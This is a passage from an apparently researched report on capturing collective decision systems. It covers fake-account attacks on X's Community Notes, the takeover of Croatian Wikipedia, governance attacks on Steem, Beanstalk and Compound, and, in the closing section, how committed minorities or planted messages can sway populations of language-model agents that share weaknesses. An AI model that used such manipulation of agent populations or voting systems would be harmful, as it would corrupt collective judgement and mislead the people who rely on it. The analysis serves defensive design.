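An attacker has to pay for software that predicts how the algorithm will treat a note, for accounts, and for the work of rating. The software costs almost nothing. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month on a cheap plan. Each rating takes ten seconds of work, which costs about five cents at California's minimum wage. If the attack needs ten ratings and one account for each, the total is 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05, or $30.50.

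The true cost is probably somewhat higher. The formula leaves out the work of giving each account a history, and 100 ratings for each of ten accounts would add $50 at the same wage. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate notes, so an attacker has to prepare well in advance. But the attacker can reuse the accounts on many notes. Even at a higher cost, the core formula alone would deter only people with very little to gain.

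Most ways of making an attack more expensive also burden honest contributors. Stricter identity checks exclude some people, puzzles that block automated voting slow everyone down, and a higher threshold delays good notes. Selvam and colleagues see more promise in random selection, which can also protect many other kinds of vote. If X allowed only a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every one that could rate a given note. Ten ratings would require about 1,000 accounts and cost about $3,000, roughly a hundred times as much as before.

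X did not adopt this rule, which would have excluded most honest ratings too, but introduced a milder measure called population sample filtering. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also shows some notes to randomly selected contributors and asks for their ratings. The algorithm calculates a separate score from these solicited ratings and withholds the note if that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Fake accounts that seek out a note can still raise its main score, but they can't easily influence the separate score unless X selects them.

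The hundredfold increase applies to the stricter design, and Selvam and colleagues give no measured figure for the filter that X deployed. Its strength should depend on how large a difference X tolerates and how many solicited ratings a note has. These ratings can be scarce. Laprevotte examined two groups of unpublished notes, and only 5.5% of one group and 28.8% of the other had at least three. The filter can keep a note from appearing, but it doesn't help a published note that a group is trying to remove.

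X has other safeguards that the $30 estimate ignores:

- **Correlated-rater detection** looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns. X can discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change.
- **A check on very active contributors** recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1%. If the new score is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings.
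- **Minimum support on each side** means that a note needs at least four Helpful ratings from contributors with positive viewpoints and four from those with negative ones.

Minimum support protects little here, because the fake accounts are already on both sides. The other two safeguards matter more when an attacker reuses accounts, because their shared history becomes easier to spot and they may become active enough for X to exclude them from the recalculation. An attacker can avoid this by using more accounts or varying their ratings, but that reduces the advantage of reusing them.

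Very active contributors could also distort the results without fake accounts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings and is much more politically polarised than contributors in general. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating the quality of each contributor's ratings and accounting for it in the score.

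A planted note might also come down quickly. Once it appears, more contributors see and rate it, and their ratings may push it back below the threshold. To keep it up, the attacker has to keep supplying new ratings to offset theirs.

### Taking notes down

Hiding a published note is easier than getting a pending one published, because a group only needs to break an agreement that already exists. Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 pending notes and 10,000 published ones. Ten accounts with established rating histories could publish 18.3% of the pending notes. A single established account could take down 24.4% of the published notes, and five could take down 66.4%.

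These figures come from a reconstruction that approximates X's core algorithm and leaves out many of the other safeguards, so the real rates are probably lower. The large difference between the two attacks is still informative. Many published notes barely qualify, with a median score of 0.416 in a version of the same reconstruction, so a few hostile ratings can remove them.

X makes removal slightly harder by letting some published notes keep their status until their score drops to 0.39. But contributors can also attach reasons to their ratings, such as missing or unreliable sources, and a note with many negative reasons needs a score of 0.5 instead of 0.40. Selvam and colleagues point out that an attacker who chose these reasons carefully might need fewer votes to remove a note.

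Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes X has already published. The comparison would cover the support, the opposition and the number of raters on each side. The note must still pass with one imaginary hostile rating of the greatest possible weight added, so one more hostile rating can't invalidate the evidence that qualified it.

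In the simulation, this rule reduced the share of published notes that one established account could take down from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it increased the share of pending notes that five accounts could publish from 4.0% to 17.7%. Making it easier for notes to qualify protects honest notes from removal, but also lets more planted notes through.

### Suppressing a whole point of view

A more ambitious group might try to suppress every helpful note that favours one side. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied this with simulated data, because nobody knows the true quality of every real note. They created 20,000 notes, each with a true helpfulness and leaning, and 10,750 contributors, each with a true leniency and viewpoint. They spread about 1.84 million ratings among them in the same uneven pattern as on X, where some notes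 receive far more than others. They then ran X's published algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true qualities.

The algorithm left many helpful notes unpublished even when all contributors were honest. In a small test in which everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic numbers of ratings, it missed about 30% to 40% under favourable conditions and more than 80% when contributors differed widely in how leniently they rated.

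Truong and colleagues then added "bad raters", who reversed their usual ratings whenever a note was helpful enough to publish. When they acted independently and did this to all helpful notes, the system published only unhelpful notes once bad raters made up about 12% of contributors.

The researchers attribute the collapse to a filter that removes contributors if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's final decisions. The filter catches most bad raters while they are rare. Once they make up around 12% of raters, they start to determine the decisions, so their ratings match and the filter leaves them in. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the results were much the same when the researchers switched the filter off.

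Coordinated bad raters targeted only helpful notes with a particular leaning. They had to make up about 20% of contributors to suppress all of these notes, probably because they rated everything else honestly and so did less damage overall. The other side's notes were unaffected. Biases among the honest contributors made the attack easier. Depending on how polarised these contributors were and which side's notes they preferred to rate, bad raters making up 5% to 19% of contributors could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

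The simulated attack is easier than a real one in some ways. The bad raters always knew how helpful a note really was, and notes qualified on their score and leaning alone, without most of X's other safeguards. No new contributors arrived to defend a note after it appeared. In other ways the simulated attack is harder, because the bad raters were scattered at random among the notes, while a real group could concentrate on a few important ones. The bad raters also did not try to disguise their viewpoints.

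The cost of reaching these shares depends on the size of the programme. X had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so a Sybil attacker would need about 61,000 accounts to make up 5% of the total, at a cost of about $182,000 a month if each account costs $3. Meta's programme had about 70,000 contributors in 2025, so 5% would take only about 3,700 accounts, or $11,000 a month at the same price. New programmes are therefore likely to be easier targets than X.

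### Five accounts in a British election

In the best-documented case of suspected political manipulation, the investigative publication Indicator identified a much smaller group of five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK general election to remove notes from 84 tweets. The tweets came from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts connected with the Conservative Party. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. The group voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets and posted its own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

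Indicator could not tell who was behind the accounts and acknowledges that the group's arguments were not always wrong. A high proportion of the notes the group targeted lost their Helpful status. Laprevotte's simulation suggests that five accounts could have this effect, at least against the core algorithm.

However, published notes often disappear without any organised campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on political posts and on posts by people with many followers were more likely to disappear. The number of ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and contributors who usually disagreed with the note's author became more negative.

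A prime minister's tweets during an election would attract this kind of opposition anyway. Political leaning is a less likely explanation for the losses, since Chuai and colleagues found that notes were less likely to disappear from right-leaning authors' posts than from left-leaning authors' posts. Their data can't distinguish coordinated manipulation from ordinary partisan disagreement. Rerunning X's algorithm without the five accounts' ratings would help measure the group's influence by showing how many of the notes would have survived. Indicator has strong evidence that the accounts coordinated but weaker evidence that they caused the notes to disappear, and it says only that the campaign "appears" to have had this effect.

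### What the agreement rule leaves out

A bridging rule gives each camp something close to a veto, whether or not its members coordinate. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed 1.9 million notes from the programme's start to March 2025. Among notes that called a post misleading, 12% reached Helpful status and 3% were judged Not Helpful. The other 85% never got enough agreement for either rating. According to Laprevotte, X still published about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

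Notes about elections did worse than average in all four countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared.

| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful status | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. Few people defend scams on political grounds, so both camps can easily agree about them.

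These percentages don't prove that X withheld accurate notes, because election notes might also be less accurate or less well written. But the algorithm would tend to produce such a gap even if election notes were just as good, since it measures agreement and has no direct information about accuracy. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an example from 2026, a false rumour on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to correct it, and none appeared.

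Delay adds to the problem. In early 2025, half of the notes that succeeded did so more than 15 hours after the original post, when many people had already seen it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest using professional fact-checkers alongside the crowd. In the United States, notes that cited professional fact-checks reached Helpful status 21% of the time, well above the average. Experts could also review claims on which the two camps will probably never agree, but many people would question the experts' neutrality. That distrust is one reason platforms turned to bridging.

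The rule also depends on the algorithm identifying the right camps. X's algorithm represents each person's viewpoint with a single number, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this number matched the main political divide reasonably well in all 13 countries they examined. Using more numbers per person could capture other divisions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then seek agreement between people who differ in tone or humour, which is unrelated to politics.

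A single number may work badly where people are divided by religion, ethnicity, language and caste as well as politics. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) warns that groups within a majority could then agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the algorithm would publish it as a consensus. The board, which advises Meta on its content policies, recommends extreme caution in such countries. It also recommends leaving out countries with a history of large coordinated disinformation networks until Meta has data showing that its safeguards work. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, that it will consider these criteria when deciding whether and where to expand the programme beyond the United States.

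## Taking over the people or votes that make the rules

A group that plants a note on X has to keep supplying ratings, because other contributors can vote the note down. A group that controls a system's rule-makers is harder to dislodge, since it can remove the people who would correct it. Suppose an online community has 100 members: 30 support a group, 40 oppose it and 30 never vote. The group loses every election 40 to 30. If it gains the power to expel members and expels 11 opponents, it wins 30 to 29 and can then decide who holds that power next.

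Volunteer communities usually give the power to make rules to trusted members, so a group has to win those members' positions. Many blockchain projects give it to people who hold tokens, which a group can buy or borrow.

### How administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each writes most of its own rules and chooses its own officers. Administrators can delete pages and block accounts. Bureaucrats appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see technical data, such as IP addresses, to help them detect when one person runs several accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, rarely intervenes in how an edition governs itself.

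Croatian Wikipedia opened in 2003. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) reconstruct its history in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* from interviews with editors and officials. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat, so newcomers could gain office only through personal connections with a small circle. Another administrator organised allies in private channels on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward, a volunteer with powers across all Wikipedia editions, this person installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. One of the checkusers later fabricated account data to defend against accusations.

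The group also used fake accounts to rig elections for administrators. Its leading member, who edited under the name Kubura, ran about 80 of them on a project where, in 2014, only about 150 people made more than five edits a month. The group had chosen the checkusers, who should have caught the fake accounts.

Once in office, the administrators blocked people who criticised them. The edition had no written policy on blocking, so critics could not point to a rule that an administrator had broken. The administrators still cited rules against other people. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had blocked someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias, on the grounds that this was hate speech. Another said that administrators watched the log of recent changes and repeatedly deleted material on LGBT subjects because of minor faults in language or style. Many editors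 gave up, which reduced opposition to the group further than the blocks alone.

The best-known example of the resulting bias is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the death toll and the much lower figures proposed by Holocaust deniers.

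An encyclopedia with this kind of bias can still have decent articles on most other subjects. In a 2011 study by Kubelka and Šoštarić, expert reviewers judged 91% of a sample of Croatian articles to be neutral, compared with 98% in the country's national encyclopedia. The sample dates from early in the group's rule, so it may understate the later damage. But an average over all subjects is a poor way to detect capture, just as general test scores did not show that a language model had learned a planted falsehood.

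In June 2021 the Foundation published an assessment in which an anonymous outside expert concluded that the group had held de facto control from at least 2011 to 2020. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the expert's description of the members as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The content matched the views of radical-right parties, but friends with similar politics could have produced it without orders from any party.

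### Why it took so long to end

Editors had complained about the Croatian administrators since about 2007. In 2013 some editors opened a request for comment, a public discussion on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers handle matters that concern several editions. That September a national newspaper put the case on its front page, and Croatia's education minister told pupils and students to avoid the Croatian edition. The administrators stayed in office for another seven years.

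A later request for comment succeeded in November 2020, when volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects banned Kubura from all of them. Others in the group lost their administrative rights in March 2021. The Foundation's assessment came out seven months after the ban, although The Record's headline credits the Foundation with banning him. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a report for the volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, quotes a participant who said that Kubura had an "army of socks" (sockpuppets, or fake accounts). This evidence may have helped the 2020 request succeed, because fake accounts break a rule that every edition shares, whereas an outsider needs to know the language and the subject to judge whether an article distorts Croatian history.

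The assessment treats the long delay as a failure of Wikipedia's whole governance system, because editors who had lost control of their edition had no effective way to appeal. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

Recovery was slow too. Volunteers usually repair ordinary vandalism quickly, but here they had ten years of articles to rewrite and few rules to build on. In June 2021, the page describing administrators' duties still had no procedure for removing an administrator. By July 2022 it contained some basic rules, but the blocking policy was still only a proposal that October. The number of people making at least five edits a month rose above 200 between 2020 and early 2022, then fell back to about 135 by July 2024. The assessment also warned that the banned administrators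 might return under new names.

### What protected other editions

The assessment partly blamed the 2003 decision to create separate editions for Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, whose speakers can understand one another. The split let editors sort themselves by nationality and political outlook. Kharazian and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the group took over only one of the editions. They propose three conditions that together make capture likely: the project is worth controlling, newcomers can't easily rise to office, and personal relationships count for more than written rules.

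| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices used to read it per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |

*The figures for editors and devices are averages since 2016, as Kharazian and colleagues report them.*

The Serbo-Croatian edition of Wikipedia had less than a quarter as many active editors as the Croatian one, yet nobody captured it. It would have been easy to take over, but editors said it was almost invisible to Croatian readers and had little appeal for nationalists. A small pool of editors isn't enough to attract a takeover if there is little to gain.

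The Croatian and Serbian editions had similar audiences, so Kharazian and colleagues attribute their different outcomes to how they governed themselves. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled offering administrator rights to anyone who stayed for a month and bureaucrat rights to anyone who stayed for two. This policy brought in people with different politics before any one faction could exclude the others, though it may seem to invite infiltrators. One editor said liberals and right-wingers were split about evenly, and another thought this mixture had kept disputes from escalating.

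The variety of the Serbian edition's editors, and their chances of reaching office, probably did more to protect it than their number did. The table shows more active editors for Serbian, but the averages cover years in which the Croatian administrators were driving people away, so the low Croatian figure is partly a result of the capture. Serbian also has more native speakers, about 7.3 million to 4.9 million. Per million speakers, the gap is modest, with about 44 active editors for Serbian and 37 for Croatian.

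The Croatian edition divided power among administrators, bureaucrats and checkusers, but this did not protect it because one circle filled all three roles. The Serbian edition had rules that made this harder. Voters in its elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made voting with fake accounts more work. The community could also vote to remove an administrator. Serbia also had a local Wikimedia association. It stayed out of content disputes, but interviewees thought its public work attracted outside attention that would have made a takeover harder to hide.

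The right to appeal to outsiders didn't distinguish the two editions either, since anyone could open a request for comment about any edition. Such appeals have also had mixed results elsewhere. A request about the Azerbaijani edition described abusive blocks, fake accounts, decisions made in private chat groups and denial of the Armenian genocide. It closed in July 2019 with one administrator removed, and a steward acknowledged that the edition's governance problems would need further work.

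### Larger editions and the Serbian bans

English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low, while the Serbian edition had ten. A group would need more than 200 administrators to hold a majority on the English edition, but only six on the Serbian one. The steward interviewed by Kharazian and colleagues said that private cliques also exist on English Wikipedia but pose little risk there because its institutions are so well established.

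The Chinese edition shows that a large community can still be vulnerable. In September 2021, after an investigation into infiltration, the Foundation banned seven users from mainland China and removed the powers of others. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) quotes Maggie Dennis of the Foundation warning that outside groups could exploit people who were "already trusted insiders". A group that can threaten an administrator doesn't have to win an election, and having many other editors doesn't protect that administrator. In December 2022 the Foundation also banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of the Arabic edition, for what it called conflict-of-interest editing. A human rights organisation accused the Saudi government of controlling them, but the Foundation did not make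 that accusation in its statement.

Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, point out another difference between the Chinese and Croatian editions, which Kharazian and colleagues don't examine. The Chinese edition's community kept readers from mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore in one edition by converting automatically between their writing systems, and it adopted a policy against favouring any one region. Bri and Bayer wonder whether similar measures could have prevented the Croatian takeover. Such measures would have kept a wider range of editors together, though they evidently didn't keep infiltrators out of the Chinese edition.

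The Serbian edition has since become a less reliable example of resistance. On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six of its most active editors, including administrators, from all Wikimedia projects. Three more administrators then gave up their powers. Two Serbian magazines had earlier accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, and much of the press treated the bans as the removal of an ultranationalist faction. But *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) cites an experienced editor who saw no sign that the six had acted together. The six included supporters and opponents of the government, and people who had shown little interest in politics.

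The Foundation has published no reasons for the bans, so they don't establish that anyone had captured the Serbian edition, though they make it unsafe to assume that nobody had. That doubt matters because the theory rests mainly on the contrast between the Croatian and Serbian editions. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, of whom five worked mainly on the Croatian edition and four on the Serbian one. None of the researchers spoke the language fluently, and two former Croatian administrators accused of leading the takeover did not reply to them. The interviews explain convincingly how the Croatian group kept power, but they are weaker evidence about which rule would have stopped it.

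### When votes are for sale

Token holders often govern blockchain projects. Each token usually counts as one vote, and software carries out whatever the voters approve, such as a payment from the treasury. Such an organisation is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Splitting a thousand tokens among a thousand fake accounts adds no votes, so a DAO doesn't need the identity checks that one person, one vote would require. But anyone with enough money can acquire a majority of the votes.

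Whether that is profitable depends on how many people vote. Let V be the value that the winner would control and p the price of a token. Let H be the number of tokens that other holders would vote against the takeover, and Q the quorum, here the minimum number of votes in favour that a proposal needs. An attacker with no allies needs slightly more than H tokens and at least Q. Even if the tokens become worthless afterwards, the takeover pays when

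V > p × max(H, Q).

Suppose a DAO has ten million tokens at $50 each and a treasury of $60 million. A majority of all the tokens would cost about $250 million, far more than the treasury holds. But if the holders of only one million tokens vote, an attacker can outvote them for about $50 million, take the treasury, and make a profit of about $10 million. If the holders of two million vote, outvoting them would cost about $100 million and the attack would lose money.

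This calculation overstates the attacker's costs if the tokens can be resold. If they lose 30% of their value after the attack, two million tokens cost the attacker only $30 million, and the takeover is profitable again. However, buying so many tokens would push up their price and raise the attacker's costs. Borrowing is cheaper still. At a fee of 0.1%, the attacker could borrow half of all the tokens for $250,000, if lenders had that many to offer.

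Sometimes tokens are so cheap that a takeover would be profitable even if everyone voted. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, mentions a project whose tokens traded at $0.11 when holders could have exchanged each one for $0.25 from the treasury.

### Steem

Steem is a blockchain best known for Steemit, a social network that pays users in cryptocurrency for popular posts. Elected "witnesses" add blocks of data to the chain and decide on changes to its software. According to *SteemOps* (2021), each user can vote for up to 30 witnesses. The 20 with the most support get permanent places in the rotation, and one more place goes to a lower-ranked witness. A vote's weight is the voter's own locked tokens plus those of anyone who has named the voter as a proxy (*Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains*, 2020).

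Each candidate a voter backs receives all of this weight. If one bloc holds 51% of the tokens that vote and another holds 49%, and each backs its own list of 20 candidates, the first bloc wins all 20 places. Power was already concentrated before the takeover. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the places seldom changed hands and suggested that a few large holders might control them.

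In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company behind Steemit. The purchase included tokens that *SoK* puts at 30% of the supply. The existing witnesses feared that Sun would use these tokens to take over, so they changed the software to freeze them. In early March three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up their customers' tokens and used them to vote for Sun's candidates, who took all 20 leading places.

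The customers had deposited these tokens for trading and had not agreed to the vote. In terms of the formula, the exchanges gave Sun a huge number of votes at almost no cost. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes, saying they had thought they were supporting a routine upgrade. The old witnesses won back some places, but neither side had the 17 witnesses needed to change the chain's rules.

Sun's opponents broke the deadlock on 20 March by leaving to launch Hive, a copy of the blockchain with its posts and accounts. They gave Steem's users matching tokens but excluded Sun's stock. *SoK* describes Sun as victorious, which is true of Steem itself, but many of its developers and users had left. Sun's opponents had already used control of the software to take away his votes, and in May the witnesses who remained on Steem did the same to their rivals. They approved an update that seized tokens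 worth about $5 million from accounts that included prominent opponents.

Leaving was possible because anyone can copy a public blockchain. Wikipedia's text is also free to copy, but a new Croatian encyclopedia would have started without Wikipedia's name or search ranking. The threat to leave is a strong check on a captured system only if its users will follow those who leave.

### Beanstalk

Steem's takeover needed the cooperation of three companies, but the attacker who took over Beanstalk on 17 April 2022 needed only a flash loan. A borrower takes out and repays a flash loan within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels the entire transaction, including the loan, so the lender doesn't ask for collateral.

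Beanstalk issued a digital coin that was meant to stay at one dollar. People who deposited assets with it received votes immediately. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority approve a proposal and carry it out at once if the proposal was at least a day old.

The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets and waited a day. Then, in one transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, deposited it to get more than two thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, and the attacker kept less than half of that. Nobody had time to respond because the votes became visible only after the money was gone.

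More voters would not have stopped the attack on Beanstalk. If twice as many tokens had opposed the attacker, the attacker would have needed a loan twice as large, but the fee would still have been tiny compared with what the attacker stood to gain.

### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, had better protection against borrowed votes, but few of its token holders took part in decisions. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, proposed moving 499,000 of the DAO's COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product it had created. The group's earlier, smaller requests had failed. The July proposal, Proposal 289, passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

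Holders of less than 7% of the ten million COMP tokens were able to commit the treasury's funds, while holders of about 87% did not vote. The winning votes were worth about $33 million, more than the sum at stake, so the takeover should have been unprofitable by the simple formula. That formula leaves out the value of the tokens after the vote, when the group's supporters still owned them. If they had bought all their tokens at the same price and kept the 499,000 from the treasury for themselves, they would have made a profit unless the price fell by more than about 42%.

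Critics called the proposal a governance attack, while its supporters called it a legitimate investment on Compound's behalf, approved under Compound's own rules. The vote was a hijacking if the money would have served the group rather than the DAO. Nobody found out, because the two sides settled during the two-day delay that Compound's software imposed before carrying out a decision. Humpy withdrew the proposal in return for support for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

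### A disputed ruling on Polymarket

Token holders sometimes control money outside their own project. On Polymarket, people bet on future events, and holders of a separate token called UMA can vote to settle disputed results. In one market in March 2025, people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. The vote settled the market as a yes, although the two governments had not signed an agreement.

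Users accused one large holder of casting about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through several accounts. That isn't a majority, so other voters must have voted the same way. Some may have thought that public statements by the two governments already amounted to an agreement. UMA's rules could also have influenced them. The system penalises people who vote with the minority, so a voter who expects a large holder to win has a reason to vote the same way, whatever the evidence.

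Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its users' expectations but refused refunds, saying that the market had not failed. Nobody has established that the large holder voted to win a bet. The weakness exists either way, because the formula's V includes every bet that a ruling decides. A price for UMA's token that is high enough to protect small markets can therefore be too low to protect a very large one.

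### Which safeguards would have helped

A **voting snapshot** would have stopped the attack on Beanstalk. The software records how many tokens each person holds before voting begins and ignores any acquired later, so a loan that lasts for one transaction brings no votes. Steem's elections never close, which leaves no obvious moment for a snapshot, but a waiting period can serve the same purpose. Hive makes newly locked tokens wait 30 days before they count towards electing witnesses. The same wait on Steem would have given its users and the exchanges' customers a month to object. Neither measure stops a buyer who is willing to wait, and a snapshot also lets people vote after they have sold their tokens and no longer have anything to lose.

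Beanstalk also lacked an **execution delay**, a fixed period between a vote and its effect. Compound's delay was only two days, but that was long enough for opponents to organise and negotiate. A delay lowers the attacker's expected gain, (1 − q)V, by raising q, the chance that somebody reverses the attack, but only if people are watching and can intervene. It also slows urgent repairs, which is why designers add emergency shortcuts like Beanstalk's.

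Compound's **quorum** of 400,000 votes was too low to block Proposal 289. A quorum of 700,000 would have blocked it, but the 633,636 votes against it would also have been too few to pass any proposal. When few people vote, a high quorum can more easily paralyse a DAO than protect it. It may be better to require more votes for large transfers than for routine decisions. Quorums don't stop an attacker who can borrow almost unlimited votes.

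The remaining option is a **veto**, which lets a separate body cancel a decision during the delay. It would have suited Compound, where the danger was visible before any money moved. A similar right of appeal could have sent the Polymarket ruling to people with no stake in the result. Veto holders become targets for capture themselves, so it is safer if they can only block decisions. They also need to explain their actions. The Wikimedia Foundation can remove administrators whom a community is unable to remove, but because it gave no reasons in the Serbian case, editors there can't tell whether it ended a capture or overruled a community that was governing itself.

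## When the participants are AI agents

Gaining control of Croatian Wikipedia took years, and winning the Compound vote took a large stock of tokens. Control may take much less time and money on a platform whose participants are AI agents, which are programs built on language models that read messages and act on them without asking a person each time. One operator can run hundreds of agents. Agents also read what other agents write, so an opinion planted in a few of them can spread to the rest.

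Many agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out in a vote as independent ones do. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, the voters' combined judgement is only as reliable as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent voters. For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. Shared weaknesses also help an attacker, because a message that fools one copy of a model will probably fool others. Claudius and its supervisor had this problem.

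### How large a committed minority has to be

A convention is a habit that people follow because others do, such as using a particular word for something. Researchers test how stable a convention is by adding a committed minority, whose members always promote an alternative, whatever anyone else does.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a whole group had settled on one name, the researchers introduced confederates who kept using another.

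Minorities of 21% or less failed, and minorities of 25% or more succeeded. When the minority failed, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. With a minority of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% adopted it. In one case, one extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name that would have served them best in their recent encounters. People who remember fewer encounters are easier to sway. If people remember about 12 encounters, the tipping point in a large population is a committed minority of 24.3%, and that share doesn't shrink as the population grows. In a close election, by contrast, a bloc can manage with a smaller share as the electorate grows. The researchers stress that 25% isn't a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to the names, and people may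 defend a real custom more stubbornly.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by AI agents. Baronchelli had also worked on the human experiment. Each population consisted of 24 or 48 copies of one model, and the agents chose letters of the alphabet instead of names. Each agent's prompt listed its last few encounters and offered a reward for matching its partner, but didn't mention a wider group.

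The critical mass varied widely across the four models. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a committed minority of 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, could overturn a convention. With Llama-2-70b-Chat, it took as many as 67%. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct sometimes abandoned a convention without any committed agents.

These differences arise partly because agents develop a preference for one letter as they interact. When a Llama-3.1 agent with no history had to choose between Q and M, it chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third encounter, it chose M about 56% of the time, because it reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After one pair of mismatches, it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same pair with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A larger minority is needed to overturn a convention when the population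 favours it. Testing a single agent would miss this bias, but an attacker could find it by running a private population of the same model.

The human and AI results are not directly comparable. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the ordinary participants switched, while the agent study required 95% of recent encounters to end in a match. The agents also remembered only three or five encounters, but that should have made them easier to sway than people, so it can't explain why one model needed 67%.

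Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that agents following a remembered script would have kept the established convention when a minority challenged it. They also found that every model they asked interpreted it as a two-player game. The objection matters for the claim that agents invent conventions by themselves, but it matters less for security, because an attacker can exploit agents' tendency to follow one another regardless of where they learned it.

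### When a captured population stays captured

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied whether the effect of an attack can last after the attackers leave. In each simulation, all the agents ran on the same model and chose between two opinions, A and B. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's current opinion and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

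Let m be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias towards A. The table shows what the formula implies for two illustrative biases when β is 2.

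| Bias towards A (h) | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group | Chance of choosing A when everyone else supports B | Where a large group that starts at B ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 3% | About 97% still support B |
| 0.3 | 77% | 6% | Nearly all support A |

With the stronger bias, a few agents defect to A, which makes the majority for B look smaller and encourages more agents to defect. With the weaker bias, the defections stop and the group stays at B, even though its members lean towards A. When β is 2, the bias must exceed about 0.27 for the group to switch to A. If β is 1 or less, a group can't get stuck this way.

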